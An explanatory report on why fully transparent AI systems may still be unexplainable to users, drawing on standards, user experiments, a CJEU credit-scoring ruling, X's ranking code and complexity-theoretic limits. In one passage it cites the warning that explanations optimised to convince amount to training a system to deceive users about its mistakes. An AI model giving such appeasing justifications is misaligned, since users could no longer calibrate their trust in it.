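# Why a fully transparent AI system may still not be explainable to its users

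## What is the difference between transparency and explainability?

Transparency is how far people can inspect an artificial intelligence (AI) system's code, data and records of what it did. Explainability is whether its users can understand why it behaves as it does. A system can be completely open to inspection even if its users don't understand its behaviour. Regulators, engineers and ethicists ask for both properties, but many writers use the words interchangeably. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth et al., 2021) cites a survey that found calls for transparency in 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines.

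Take a driverless shuttle on a fixed route through a town. The operator has published its code and its logs, the time-stamped records of sensor readings and actions. The braking rule is short:

brake = person ahead OR (road wet AND night AND school near)

A self-driving shuttle stops on an empty street one rainy evening, and a passenger asks why. The operator has hidden nothing. The log entry for that second shows no person, a wet road, night, a school within range, and the brake command. Someone who can find that entry and match it against the braking rule can tell why the shuttle stopped. The passenger cannot do this from her seat, and she wants a one-sentence explanation.

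### Models, parameters and black boxes

The braking rule fits on one line because a programmer wrote it. Suppose the shuttle's computer also uses a model, a program that turns an input into an output, to label each camera image "person" or "no person". Nobody writes the rules of this kind of model by hand. Engineers supply many labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called parameters, until the model's outputs mostly match the labels. A neural network, the dominant type of model, may have billions of parameters.

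People call such a model a black box when, in the description of Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*, it gives no insight into the connection between input and output. That can happen for two quite different reasons. The owner may keep the parameters secret, which is the sense in *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of openness in language models. Or the parameters may be public and still tell a reader nothing. Rozario and Čevora (2023), in *Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for*, argue that deep neural networks will never yield a detailed account of how they reached a conclusion, because people cannot take in so many parameters and interactions. A simplified account is possible, they add, at a cost in accuracy. Publication cures secrecy and does nothing for the other problem. (Confusingly, accident investigators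 use "black box" for the flight recorder, a device that exists to make events traceable.)

Some explanations are built into the system. The shuttle's braking rule is one, and so is a small decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow from top to bottom. For a neural network, someone usually has to construct the explanation afterwards with a separate program, and researchers call the result post hoc. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, describes how one popular method, LIME, does it: the program makes many slightly altered copies of the input, records how the model's output changes, and fits a much simpler stand-in model that imitates the original in the neighbourhood of that one case. The user then gets the stand-in's reasons. (Some authors use "post hoc" merely for an explanation given after the event, however it came about.)

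The stand-in's reasons may not be the system's own. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what produced the behaviour. Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) grade systems on it in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*. They place high confidence in explanations that come directly from the decision-making module or its log. Explanations from a stand-in, or proxy model, need checking, for instance by changing the supposed reason and seeing whether the behaviour changes too. For the shuttle, an engineer could replay the evening in simulation with a dry road.

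Two of the systems they graded were a mobile service robot and ChatGPT, which they asked for sightseeing recommendations. The robot logged what it did and why, so its explanations were reliable and could cover a broad range of questions, but the developers had to put each one together by hand. ChatGPT answered nearly every type of question fluently, but there was no assurance that its answers reflected the real reasons. The robot is more like the shuttle, because everything needed for a good explanation exists but the user does not have one.

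### Rival definitions

Whether a fully transparent system can fail to be explainable depends partly on how people define the two words, and they don't agree on the definitions. Mei and colleagues list seven definitions of transparency in use, including disclosing what happens to consumer data and disclosing how a system treats different groups.

Some definitions describe transparency in terms of access. Rozario and Čevora adopt the Royal Society's definitions, in which transparency is how accessible a system's internal mechanics, training and prediction process are, and explainability is how or why it reached a conclusion. On their account, a perfectly transparent system comes with all its source code and training data. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, make a similar distinction. Transparency methods let people inspect a system's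 inner workings, while explainability methods explain the "counterfactual dependencies" of its decisions, meaning what would have had to differ for the decision to change. Reading the shuttle's code is a form of inspection, while "on a dry road it would have kept going" states a dependency. Anybody who can read a one-line rule can work out its dependencies, but nobody can do so by reading a billion parameters. On these definitions, the claim that transparency does not bring explainability could in principle be false for a particular system.

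Other authors include comprehension in their definition of transparency. P7001, which Winfield and colleagues helped to write, began as a draft standard of the IEEE, an international association of engineers. The draft defines transparency as the transfer of honest, causally relevant information to a stakeholder "in a form meaningful to the stakeholder". Explainability is then the part of transparency that non-experts can access. The shuttle's public log is not transparent to the passenger by that definition, and "transparent to her but not explainable to her" is close to a contradiction.

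Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019), in *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, get to the same place more formally. They write L for the learning algorithm, R × F for the training records and their features, and T for the labels the algorithm should predict. An interpretation function I returns some representation of L's logic, and the explanation E is what the user makes of it:

E = I(L(R × F, T))

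An interpretation is faithful if its logic resembles that of the underlying algorithm, and explicit if the intended user can readily understand it. In a transparent system, the interpretation has both properties and is practically identical to the algorithm. Explainability is the understanding the user has actually achieved. By these definitions, the user can already follow the logic of a fully transparent system, so this report's title claim is false unless transparency depends on the user. Rosenfeld and Richardson expect two users to arrive at different explanations from the same interpretation, so a system may be transparent to an engineer but opaque to a passenger.

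*The Trust Calibration Maturity Model* (2025), a scheme for rating AI systems, also makes understanding part of transparency. Its top grade for transparency requires tests with end users to confirm that their mental picture of the system is accurate. According to *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026), the computer scientist Zachary Lipton counts simulatability as one mark of transparency, meaning that a person can follow each step of the decision in their head.

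P7001's drafters list as an unresolved difficulty whether a system counts as transparent when people can examine every part of it but still cannot understand what the parts do together. They think deep neural networks may be such a case. They also remark that these networks challenge explainability but not necessarily transparency, which makes sense only if transparency means access. *Explainable AI the Latest Advancements and New Trends* (2025) states perhaps most plainly that a system can be transparent but not interpretable, but it also defines interpretability as a component of transparency. These two positions contradict each other, so the paper's statement is weak support for the claim.

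People who build these systems differ in the same way over what transparency means. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026), an interview study of early adopters who build teams of language-model agents, some participants used the word to mean letting developers see the system's inner workings so they can debug it. Others meant telling users what the system can and cannot do. One said developers need the detail to isolate bugs, while end users are better served by summaries.

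There is less dispute about explainability, which recent papers tend to define in relation to the recipient. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines it as a system's ability to provide information that helps a human understand that system or another one. In the paper's running example, a smart coffee machine refuses an order, and a phone app later tells the owner that the machine was cleaning itself. The paper then tightens its definition of an explanation to require that the information be provably correct and measurably contribute to understanding, a standard that few explanations in use today would meet.

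From here on, transparency means the degree to which a system's workings (code, parameters, data, logs) are open to inspection. Explainability means the degree to which a particular user can take in, understand and accept accurate explanations of the system's behaviour. The two are defined separately so that how often one occurs without the other is an empirical question.

*Contextual Trust* (2023) describes three kinds of transparency distinguished by the philosopher Kathleen Creel: functional transparency (knowing the rules a system follows), structural transparency (knowing how the code carries them out) and run transparency (knowing what happened on one occasion, with that input and hardware). A system can have one kind without another. If the operator had published the braking rule but no logs, even an expert could not have told whether the shuttle stopped for the school or for a pedestrian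 who then walked off. "Fully transparent" here means transparent in all three ways.

### From open system to accepted explanation

No single author seems to have originated the claim that a fully transparent system can remain unexplained to its users. Different people have supplied its parts. Mei and colleagues point out that even with perfect information about a model, fitting explanations to diverse audiences remains a hard problem. Zhong calls the recipient's understanding "an empirical question, not an automatic consequence of making model information visible". He traces a path from evidence, through the selection and presentation of an account, to the recipient's own reading of it. Leue and colleagues treat content, presentation and timing as separate requirements. Put together, and with acceptance added at the end, these give five steps that an explanation has to pass:

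1. The explainer selects the facts that answer the question. Wet road, night and school go in; tyre pressure stays out. Selection always loses information.
2. The explainer expresses them in some form, such as speech, text, a picture or a warning light. A raw log entry is also a form, though a poor one for a passenger.
3. The passenger perceives the message. If it appears on a screen behind her, or while she is on the phone, she misses it. Leue and colleagues cite work that would time explanations to the recipient's attention for this reason.
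4. She understands it. If she comes away thinking the shuttle stops whenever it rains, she has perceived the explanation and got it wrong, since all three conditions had to hold together.
5. She accepts it, meaning that she believes it and is willing to act on it, for example by staying in her seat instead of pulling the emergency handle.

If any of these steps fails, the code is still public. Success at one step also does not guarantee success at another. Users may immediately accept the message "It stopped for your safety" even though it tells them almost nothing. Rosenfeld and Richardson call a message aimed only at the last step a "justification". It gives users reasons to accept a decision but need not reflect how the system made it. Critch and Krueger consider such messages dangerous. They write that the goal should be "to inform human users, never to appease or convince them", because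 a system optimised to convince is in effect training to deceive people whenever it has made a mistake. The definition of explainability above therefore includes accuracy as well as acceptance.

Conversely, Winfield and colleagues note that explaining a system's actions does not necessarily make them completely transparent. The sociologist Elena Esposito goes further and argues that explanation does not require transparency at all.

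### Trust and trustworthiness

Accepting an explanation is different from trusting the system. Trust is an attitude of the user, and it doesn't affect the system's trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves trust. For example, a passenger may willingly ride in a shuttle with failing brakes and refuse to board one that works properly. Her trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the shuttle's actual reliability.

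Much of the literature does not distinguish transparency from explainability. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023), a review of papers on AI ethics, found that authors commonly assume transparency or explainability will "build trust", but found little empirical evidence on whether or how they do so. In some cases explanations had made users more willing to trust AI, while in others transparency had made them less willing. The reviewed authors also seldom asked whether the explanations were accurate.

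Kästner and colleagues call the common assumption that explanations raise trust the explainability-trust hypothesis. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) reports one of their reasons for the mixed results, that an explanation can expose a fault the user would otherwise have missed. Suppose the shuttle stops on another evening and the passenger hears that the road is wet, but she sees dry asphalt. She accepts that this is why the shuttle stopped, correctly concludes that the moisture sensor is broken, and trusts the shuttle less. Her trust should fall in this case, but a study that measured only whether explanations raise trust would count it as a failure.

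Winfield and colleagues write that transparency "both builds and calibrates confidence" in a system. These two goals coincide when the system is reliable but conflict when it is unreliable, and in that case only calibration is worth having. Mei and colleagues describe the aim better when they say that users should have the means to decide for themselves whether a system and its decisions are trustworthy.

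### How IEEE P7001 measures transparency

The P7001 draft became IEEE 7001-2021, the Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems. IEEE (2022) lists it as active, approved in December 2021 and published in March 2022, and offers it free of charge. The standard is intended to let assessors test a system's transparency.

The draft starts from the premise that different people need different things, and names five groups of stakeholders: end users, the wider public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0, no transparency, to 5. For end users, level 1 is a manual that sets out how a robot will behave in different circumstances, and level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?" in speech or text. A level 4 robot can also answer hypothetical questions, such as what it would do if its owner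 fell down. The draft leaves level 5 undefined for end users, but Winikoff and colleagues, in their 2025 summary of the scale, describe it as continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context.

Accident investigators have different needs. Their scale in the draft starts with a device that records the surroundings, and by level 4 the robot must log the reasons for its high-level decisions. The difference has mattered in practice. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the simple recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

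The scales are independent, so a shuttle with excellent logs could score 4 or 5 for investigators and 0 for its passengers. It would still comply with the draft, which requires only level 1 for one group, although Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare statement of compliance would mislead. The gap that P7001's definition of transparency seems to rule out therefore reappears in its scoring as a difference between groups.

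The scores also don't cover the later steps, because an assessor checks only whether a feature is present. Winikoff and colleagues object that the draft's worked example of a medical diagnosis system doesn't establish how the explanations are produced or whether they match the actual reasons. The presence of a "why" button also doesn't show that anyone who pressed it understood the answer. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have since addressed explainability and transparency in separate documents. The specification TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets out explainability aims for users, developers, auditors and others, and the standard 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025) classifies the information that transparency calls for.

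## Does disclosing everything make a system understood?

Disclosure can make a very small system understandable, at least to someone who only wants to predict its output. It has helped much less with larger systems. The best evidence comes from a series of experiments that compared people who saw a whole model with people who saw none of it. A court ruling on credit scores, the published code of a social network and AI-written mathematical proofs are less direct evidence, because either part of the system stayed secret or nobody measured what the readers understood.

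### A house-price model in full view

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people priced apartments from the Upper West Side of New York with a model's help. The model was a linear regression, which multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed number, its coefficient, and adds up the results. The smaller version used two features:

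price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

The larger version used eight, including the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway.

For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and randomly split them into five groups. Four groups used a model with either two or eight features and with its coefficients either shown or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments with all eight features listed. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so the groups with a model differed only in how the researchers presented it. People who saw the coefficients had the entire formula and every input needed to calculate a price. They lacked only the sales records behind the coefficients.

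After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw the actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price.

Those who saw the two-feature formula were much better than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions. By the definition used here, disclosure was enough to make the small model explainable to them, at least for that purpose. But those who saw all eight coefficients did worst of the four groups, behind people who saw no coefficients. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the second experiment gave the same result. A spreadsheet can compute an eight-term sum instantly, but few people can do it in their heads for twelve apartments in a row.

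Seeing the formula did not improve participants' use of the model. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, who would have done better to copy its predictions. Yet those shown the two-feature formula strayed as far from the model's predictions as those given the eight-feature black box. They did report slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this difference disappeared in the second experiment.

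The most surprising results came from the last two apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula priced it $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom, because it ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. Every group with a model priced this apartment higher than the group without one. People who could see the coefficients, including the one responsible for the mistake, stayed closer to the inflated figure than people who could not. The other apartment was less unusual, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. For that one, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model, although those who saw the coefficients ended up further from the actual sale price.

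Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display had overloaded people and made them overlook the odd layout. They also suspected that the guessing task had affected people who were shown a black box. These people wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed that its prediction would be lower, and they had that lower number in front of them when they gave their own estimate. If so, their mistaken idea of the model helped them correct its prediction.

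In the third experiment, participants priced all the apartments before they encountered the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients vanished. The fourth experiment dropped the guessing task and showed half the participants a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the formula were again worse at correcting the model than those who didn't. With the warning, the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups. This fits the overload account, though the experiment did not measure overload. It also means that one sentence about the relevant fact helped people even though the complete formula had not.

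The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, to check that New York's prices had not caused the results. It reproduced all the main findings. No independent team appears to have repeated the study. A related test, *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), let participants edit text and watch how a model's predictions and explanations changed. Afterwards, participants predicted the model's output on new examples only slightly better than random guessing, and the explanations made no difference. This was true even for a linear model, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights. Participants' success with the two-feature formula may therefore depend on having only two numbers to remember.

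All participants in the apartment study were laypeople, and they used one kind of model on one task. The researchers expect that data scientists or specialists might perform differently.

### A formula is not an explanation in European law

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in court papers. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to such a decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The company sent CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. The score showed very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

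An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was inadequate. The company added nothing, so CK asked a court in Vienna to enforce the ruling. That court asked an expert what the company had to tell her. The expert's answer came close to full disclosure of the calculation: CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

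The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, whether the GDPR required so much. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court confirmed that CK had a right to an explanation, but held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy it on its own, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. However complicated the calculation, the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, which would tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, it might tell her that a different address would have given her a better score.

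The Court argued from the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people contest automated decisions, and they cannot do that effectively without understanding the reasons. The Court was setting a legal standard, not observing how people read formulas. CK never received the formula, so nobody knows whether she would have understood it. The Court also did not forbid companies from supplying a formula alongside an explanation.

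The expert had good reason to ask for more detail, because a short counterfactual may be clear but false. CK had already received a score at odds with the refusal, and she could not have checked a counterfactual without that detail. The Court partly addressed this concern by requiring the company to explain how it had reached the rating behind the refusal and why that rating differed from the score it sent her.

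Trade secrets limit what CK can see. If a company believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer gets. The Court of Justice of the European Union stressed in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) that national law may not exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian statute did. The law firm Stibbe, in *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"*, considers it unclear how much a company must hand over. Some commentators think the authority must receive the full secret, while others think less will do. A judge may therefore read the formula while CK receives only an explanation in plain words.

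### X's published ranking code

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published parts of the program that chooses posts for its users' "For You" feeds, first in 2023 and again in January 2026. The 2026 version uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to estimate how likely a user is to reply to a post, like it, block its author and so on. The program then combines these probabilities into a score. In outline:

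score = w₁ × P(reply) + w₂ × P(like) + … − w₃ × P(block)

The January release contained the structure of this calculation but not the weights (w₁, w₂, w₃), the parameters of the network that estimates the probabilities, or the data X trained it on. Readers can tell that a block counts against a post and a reply counts in its favour, but not how strongly, according to heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm*. X said it had left the weights out "for security reasons", according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). X had published the weights in 2023, so outsiders could see then that one reply counted for as much as 27 retweets, or 75 if the author of the post answered the reply.

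Even with the weights, users could not work out from the earlier release why a particular tweet had appeared in their feeds. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that this also requires the trained models, which Twitter had withheld. Twitter had also withheld most of the code for training the models that detect rule-breaking posts, out of concern that people would use it to evade detection.

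Many users nevertheless found explanations in the January code. Engadget describes long threads of advice on how to reach more people, such as posting video or keeping to one subject. One thread had more than 350,000 views. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had released. Readers of these threads could become confident in an unfounded account of the feed, which they might not have done if X had published nothing.

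Bessi's (2026) *xAI*, an engineer's commentary, calls the January code readable but not runnable. In May, X added what it describes as a runnable pipeline covering the whole process (X, 2026), along with components for advertising and for analysing the content of posts. Bessi counts 187 changed files and more than 18,000 added lines in the update. Engineers can now test more of the system, but other users also have more code to read.

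Publishing the parameters of the model X actually uses would go further. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model, called an open-weight model, so an outsider could change one feature of a post and see whether its score changed. X says it adapted its ranking network from the published code of Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. That code is not a substitute because, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the final model inside X and its training data are missing.

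Publishing the weights would let anyone read the parameters, but nobody could interpret them, as the previous section described. X's own engineers can presumably already see everything that outsiders can't. Thickstun believes that as X hands more decisions to neural networks, even these engineers are losing sight of how the system makes them. If he is right, even access close to full disclosure hasn't been enough for them to understand the system. However, he was judging from outside the company and did not study what its engineers understand.

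### Proofs that a computer has checked

In 2026, AI systems solved several open mathematical problems, and some of the proofs are written in formal languages such as Lean. A program checks that every step in such a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Anyone can open the file and inspect any line, and nothing in it is approximate.

A machine-checked proof is a transparent output, but the AI system that produced it may be completely closed, and the proof doesn't record how the system found it or what else it tried. A reader can know that the theorem is true without that record, and without understanding the argument, because the checker has verified the proof. Mathematicians usually want to know more, such as which idea makes the proof work and whether it would work on other problems. The checker doesn't distinguish the decisive step from the routine ones, so someone still has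 to find it.

The organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, have adopted a rule in response to this concern. *Explaining the New Policies* gives the programme committee's reasoning: AI tools make it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Such authors probably couldn't explain their result or answer questions about it. The conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another, and talks by authors who cannot answer basic questions would defeat that purpose.

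Every submission to STOC 2027 needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author explains the main ideas, the difficulties and how the paper overcomes them. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow authors to use AI to prepare the slides, but a human author has to appear and give the talk, which should reflect the authors' own understanding. The video may not supply a proof that the paper lacks. The committee says it mainly evaluates the paper, but the instructions allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

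The committee also had more practical worries about the number and quality of submissions. STOC received about 800 in each of the previous two years, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, many of them mediocre. STOC's public list has 1,665. Requiring a video makes careless submissions take more work, so the rule would have some use even if every author understood every proof. The rule applies to all papers, including those a computer has checked.

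The committee calls its policies experiments, and this one has no results yet because authors will not receive decisions until February 2027. So far, the rule is evidence of what 99 specialists expect to go wrong. They want a human explanation even from authors whose papers are complete and public.

### Where disclosure did help

In the apartment experiments, the fact people needed was already on the screen, and a sentence pointing to it helped them. The Court of Justice asked companies to give their customers similar help, and STOC asks the same of authors. X's users are worse off because much of the information that would answer their questions is not public.

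People with the skill and time to examine a system themselves have gained more from disclosure. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their misleading apartments by reading the model's coefficients, which showed at once that it would overprice extra bathrooms. They note that such a weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. Seeing the same coefficients did not help participants catch the error, but they were trying to price a series of apartments rather than looking for a flaw, as the researchers were.

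Twitter's 2023 code also gave specialists firmer evidence of something Musk had already announced, that paying subscribers would get a boost. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, reports that the code contained multipliers for verified users. The researcher Jonathan Stray pointed out that if the boost counted as paid promotion, American regulators might require Twitter to label those tweets as advertisements. An outsider could raise that question without knowing why any particular tweet had appeared in someone's feed.

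Audits of this kind take work and can go out of date. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) used versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find definitions and trace references between files, and the researchers then verified each statement about the code themselves. They checked against one frozen copy of the code, but Musk had said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours.

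## Why must an explanation leave things out?

People can take in only a simplified account of a large AI system, and simplifying usually loses information. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that more is lost as models grow. Too much information overwhelms people, which limits how much an explanation can usefully contain. Models have no such limit, so an explanation of a larger model has to compress it more. A picture can convey more than a paragraph for the same effort, but for any one form of explanation, the compression still increases with the size of the model.

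This compression is lossy, so nobody can recover the original from the result. Sarkar points out that capturing everything behind a single prediction would require a complete listing, including every parameter and every intermediate value the network calculated. If the listing also covered the training data, reading it could take decades. Sarkar estimates that one person working eight hours a day would need more than 40 years to check the labels on the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection for training image classifiers, at 30 seconds a picture.

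The argument's weak point is that Sarkar measures a model by its number of parameters, even though a model with many parameters may still behave simply. Sarkar mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. An explanation of such a network has to leave out less than the parameter count suggests. A stricter argument needs a measure of how complicated the model's behaviour is, regardless of how engineers implemented it.

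### Why a simpler account must be wrong somewhere

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses a measure of this kind called Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that gives the same output as f for every input. A table listing what the shuttle does in every possible situation might fill a book, but if the one-line braking rule reproduces the whole table, the table's complexity is at most the length of that line. Switching to another programming language changes K by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for complicated functions.

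Rao treats an AI system as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. This is narrower than the sense used so far, a message that helps someone understand. Rao's kind of explanation has to give an output for every input, as a stand-in model does. The set of explanations of at most k bits is

I(k) = all functions g with K(g) ≤ k

Rao then compares the outputs of f and g. For a yes/no decision, the distance between them is 0 if they agree and 1 if they disagree. There are two ways to turn these distances into a single error:

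worst-case error = the largest distance for any input

expected error = the average distance, weighted by how often each input occurs

The explanation error of f at k bits is the smallest error that any explanation in I(k) achieves. Rao's central theorem is that an explanation simpler than the system must differ from it on some input. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that g is simpler than f, so K(g) < K(f), and yet g agrees with f on every input.
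2. Then f and g are the same function, because their outputs are all that defines them here.
3. The shortest program for g therefore also computes f. Its length is K(g).
4. K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, so K(f) cannot be greater than K(g).
5. This contradicts the first step, so g must disagree with f on at least one input.

Rao's version requires g to be simpler by some constant margin, but the proof works without the margin as long as we measure the complexity of both functions on the same machine. The proof applies to any system and any way of producing g, because it uses only the definition of "shortest". For the same reason, it doesn't show how often the explanation is wrong. The theorem holds equally for an explanation that is wrong on one input in a billion and one that is wrong on nearly all of them.

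### Counting the possible rules

Counting the possible rules shows how few have a short, exact explanation. Suppose the shuttle has ten yes/no signals: person ahead, road wet, night, school near, and six others, such as whether a door is open. They can combine in 2^10 = 1,024 ways. A rule assigns "brake" or "don't brake" to each combination, so there are 2^1024 possible rules, a number with 309 digits.

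There are far fewer short descriptions. The number of strings of up to 20 bits is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^20 = 2^21 − 1 = 2,097,151

Each string describes at most one rule, so almost every rule has no description that short. Twenty bits is very little, less than three letters at seven bits each. The sentence "It brakes when someone is ahead" has 31 characters, or 217 bits, but there are fewer than 2^218 descriptions up to that length, a minute fraction of the 2^1024 rules.

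Tolerating some mistakes does not help much. Fewer than 2^346 rules differ from any given rule in 64 situations or fewer. There are fewer than 2^21 descriptions of up to 20 bits, so together they can match fewer than 2^367 rules with at most 64 mistakes each.

A counting argument proves that most conceivable rules have no short explanation. But engineers don't pick rules at random, and the shuttle's one-line rule is one of the rare ones with a short description. The proof therefore doesn't establish whether a particular neural network has a short explanation.

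### Every stop or one stop

"It brakes when someone is ahead" is a simpler function than the shuttle's braking rule. It gives the right answer in all 512 situations with a person ahead. It wrongly predicts no braking when nobody is ahead but the road is wet, it is night and a school is near. Those conditions fix four signals and the other six can take any values, which makes 2^6 = 64 situations. If all 1,024 situations are equally likely, the expected error is 64/1,024, or 6.25%. The worst-case error is 1, and it would still be 1 if the explanation were wrong in only one situation.

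In practice, some situations are much rarer than others. Suppose the road is wet 10% of the time, it is dark for 30% of the shuttle's running hours, and a school is in range for 5% of the route. If these conditions vary independently, all three occur together only 0.15% of the time, and the short explanation is wrong no more often than that.

This low figure is an average over all driving, so it understates how often the short explanation is wrong when passengers ask for one. They rarely ask why the shuttle stopped for a pedestrian, but they do ask why it stopped on an empty street, and the short explanation is wrong about every one of those stops. An average that reflected what matters to users would weight each situation by how often someone wants it explained.

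An explanation of one particular stop can still be exact. "It stopped because the road was wet, it was dark and there was a school nearby" mentions three of the ten signals, and the shuttle would have stopped whatever the values of the other seven. The explanation is therefore correct for that evening and for 127 other situations. It leaves out what the shuttle does in the remaining 896, which the passenger didn't ask about. Rao proves a general version: for explanations of a given length, the smallest worst-case error in the neighbourhood of one input is never greater than the smallest worst-case error over all inputs.

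### Choosing which inputs to show

The three signals were easy to find because the rule is short. For a neural network that classifies images, someone has to decide which of thousands of pixels to show. One way to choose comes from rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. It gives the fewest bits a message can use (its rate) while keeping the error in the reconstruction (its distortion) below a chosen limit. Compressing a photograph involves the same trade-off, since a smaller file gives a blurrier picture.

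Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, apply this to a single decision. They keep a chosen set S of inputs at their actual values, fill in all the others at random, and see how much the model's output changes:

D(S) = the average of ½ × (original output − new output)²

The best explanation of a given accuracy is the smallest set S that keeps D(S) below the limit. For the shuttle's stop on the rainy evening, counting "brake" as 1 and "don't brake" as 0 and setting each hidden signal by a coin toss, the figures are:

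| Signals shown | Chance that the shuttle still brakes | Distortion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9/16 | 7/32 |
| Wet road | 5/8 | 3/16 |
| Wet road, night | 3/4 | 1/8 |
| Wet road, night, school near | 1 | 0 |

For a stop with a pedestrian in front, "person ahead" alone would bring the distortion to zero.

The method leaves out the fact that the street was empty, because the three signals determine the outcome either way. The passenger may still want to know this if she is wondering whether the shuttle detected someone she didn't see. It also matters to the counterfactual explanation that the shuttle would have kept going on a dry road, which would be false if a pedestrian were in front. The smallest sufficient set of facts therefore depends on the question. It also depends on how the hidden inputs vary, and setting them by coin toss produces combinations that would never occur on a real street.

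Finding the smallest set can be extremely hard. Macdonald and colleagues prove that, when some distortion is allowed, no fast method can always get much closer to the smallest set than showing every input would. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe. This is a worst-case result, and in practice they use an approximation that gives each input a relevance score between 0 and 1. On two collections of images, it did better than established methods, especially when it showed only a few pixels. The comparison favoured it somewhat, because the test measured the same trade-off that the method optimises.

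### When the output is a page of text

A brake command is a single bit, which makes an exact explanation of one stop much easier. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extend the theory to systems with longer and partly random outputs, such as language models. They call an explanation completely faithful if a computer could use it to work out, to any precision, how likely the system is to give each possible output. For an input x with correct output y, they prove that

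−log Q(y|x) + L|e| + 2 log(L|e| + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c

Q(y|x) is the probability that the system gives the correct output, so the first term is small when the system performs well. The explanation e has |e| characters of at most L bits each. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input, and c is a constant.

A completely faithful explanation has to be long if the correct answers are complicated and the system is good at giving them. Anyone who had the explanation could calculate the probability of every output, and a code could then pick out the correct one. The more probable that output is under the system, the fewer bits the code needs. Together, the explanation and the code describe the correct output, so their combined length can't be less than the length of its shortest description. When the system is good at giving correct answers, the code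 is short, so the explanation must make up most of that length.

For the shuttle, C(y|x) is close to zero, so the inequality allows a short, exact explanation. It may not allow one when a language model answers a difficult question at length, even if the user asks only about that one answer.

This conclusion holds only if the correct answers are complicated in a way that the first term doesn't already account for. If the system's own uncertainty is as large as C(y|x), the inequality sets no minimum length for the explanation. Suzuki and Wang reply that this is not generally the case. They can't calculate C(y|x) for real tasks, so they argue from history. Nobody had written a program that generated good text before large language models, which suggests that no short program can do it. They also prove nothing about explanations that are only mostly faithful, although they recommend explanations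 of this kind, which cover the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

### Where the theory is weaker than it looks

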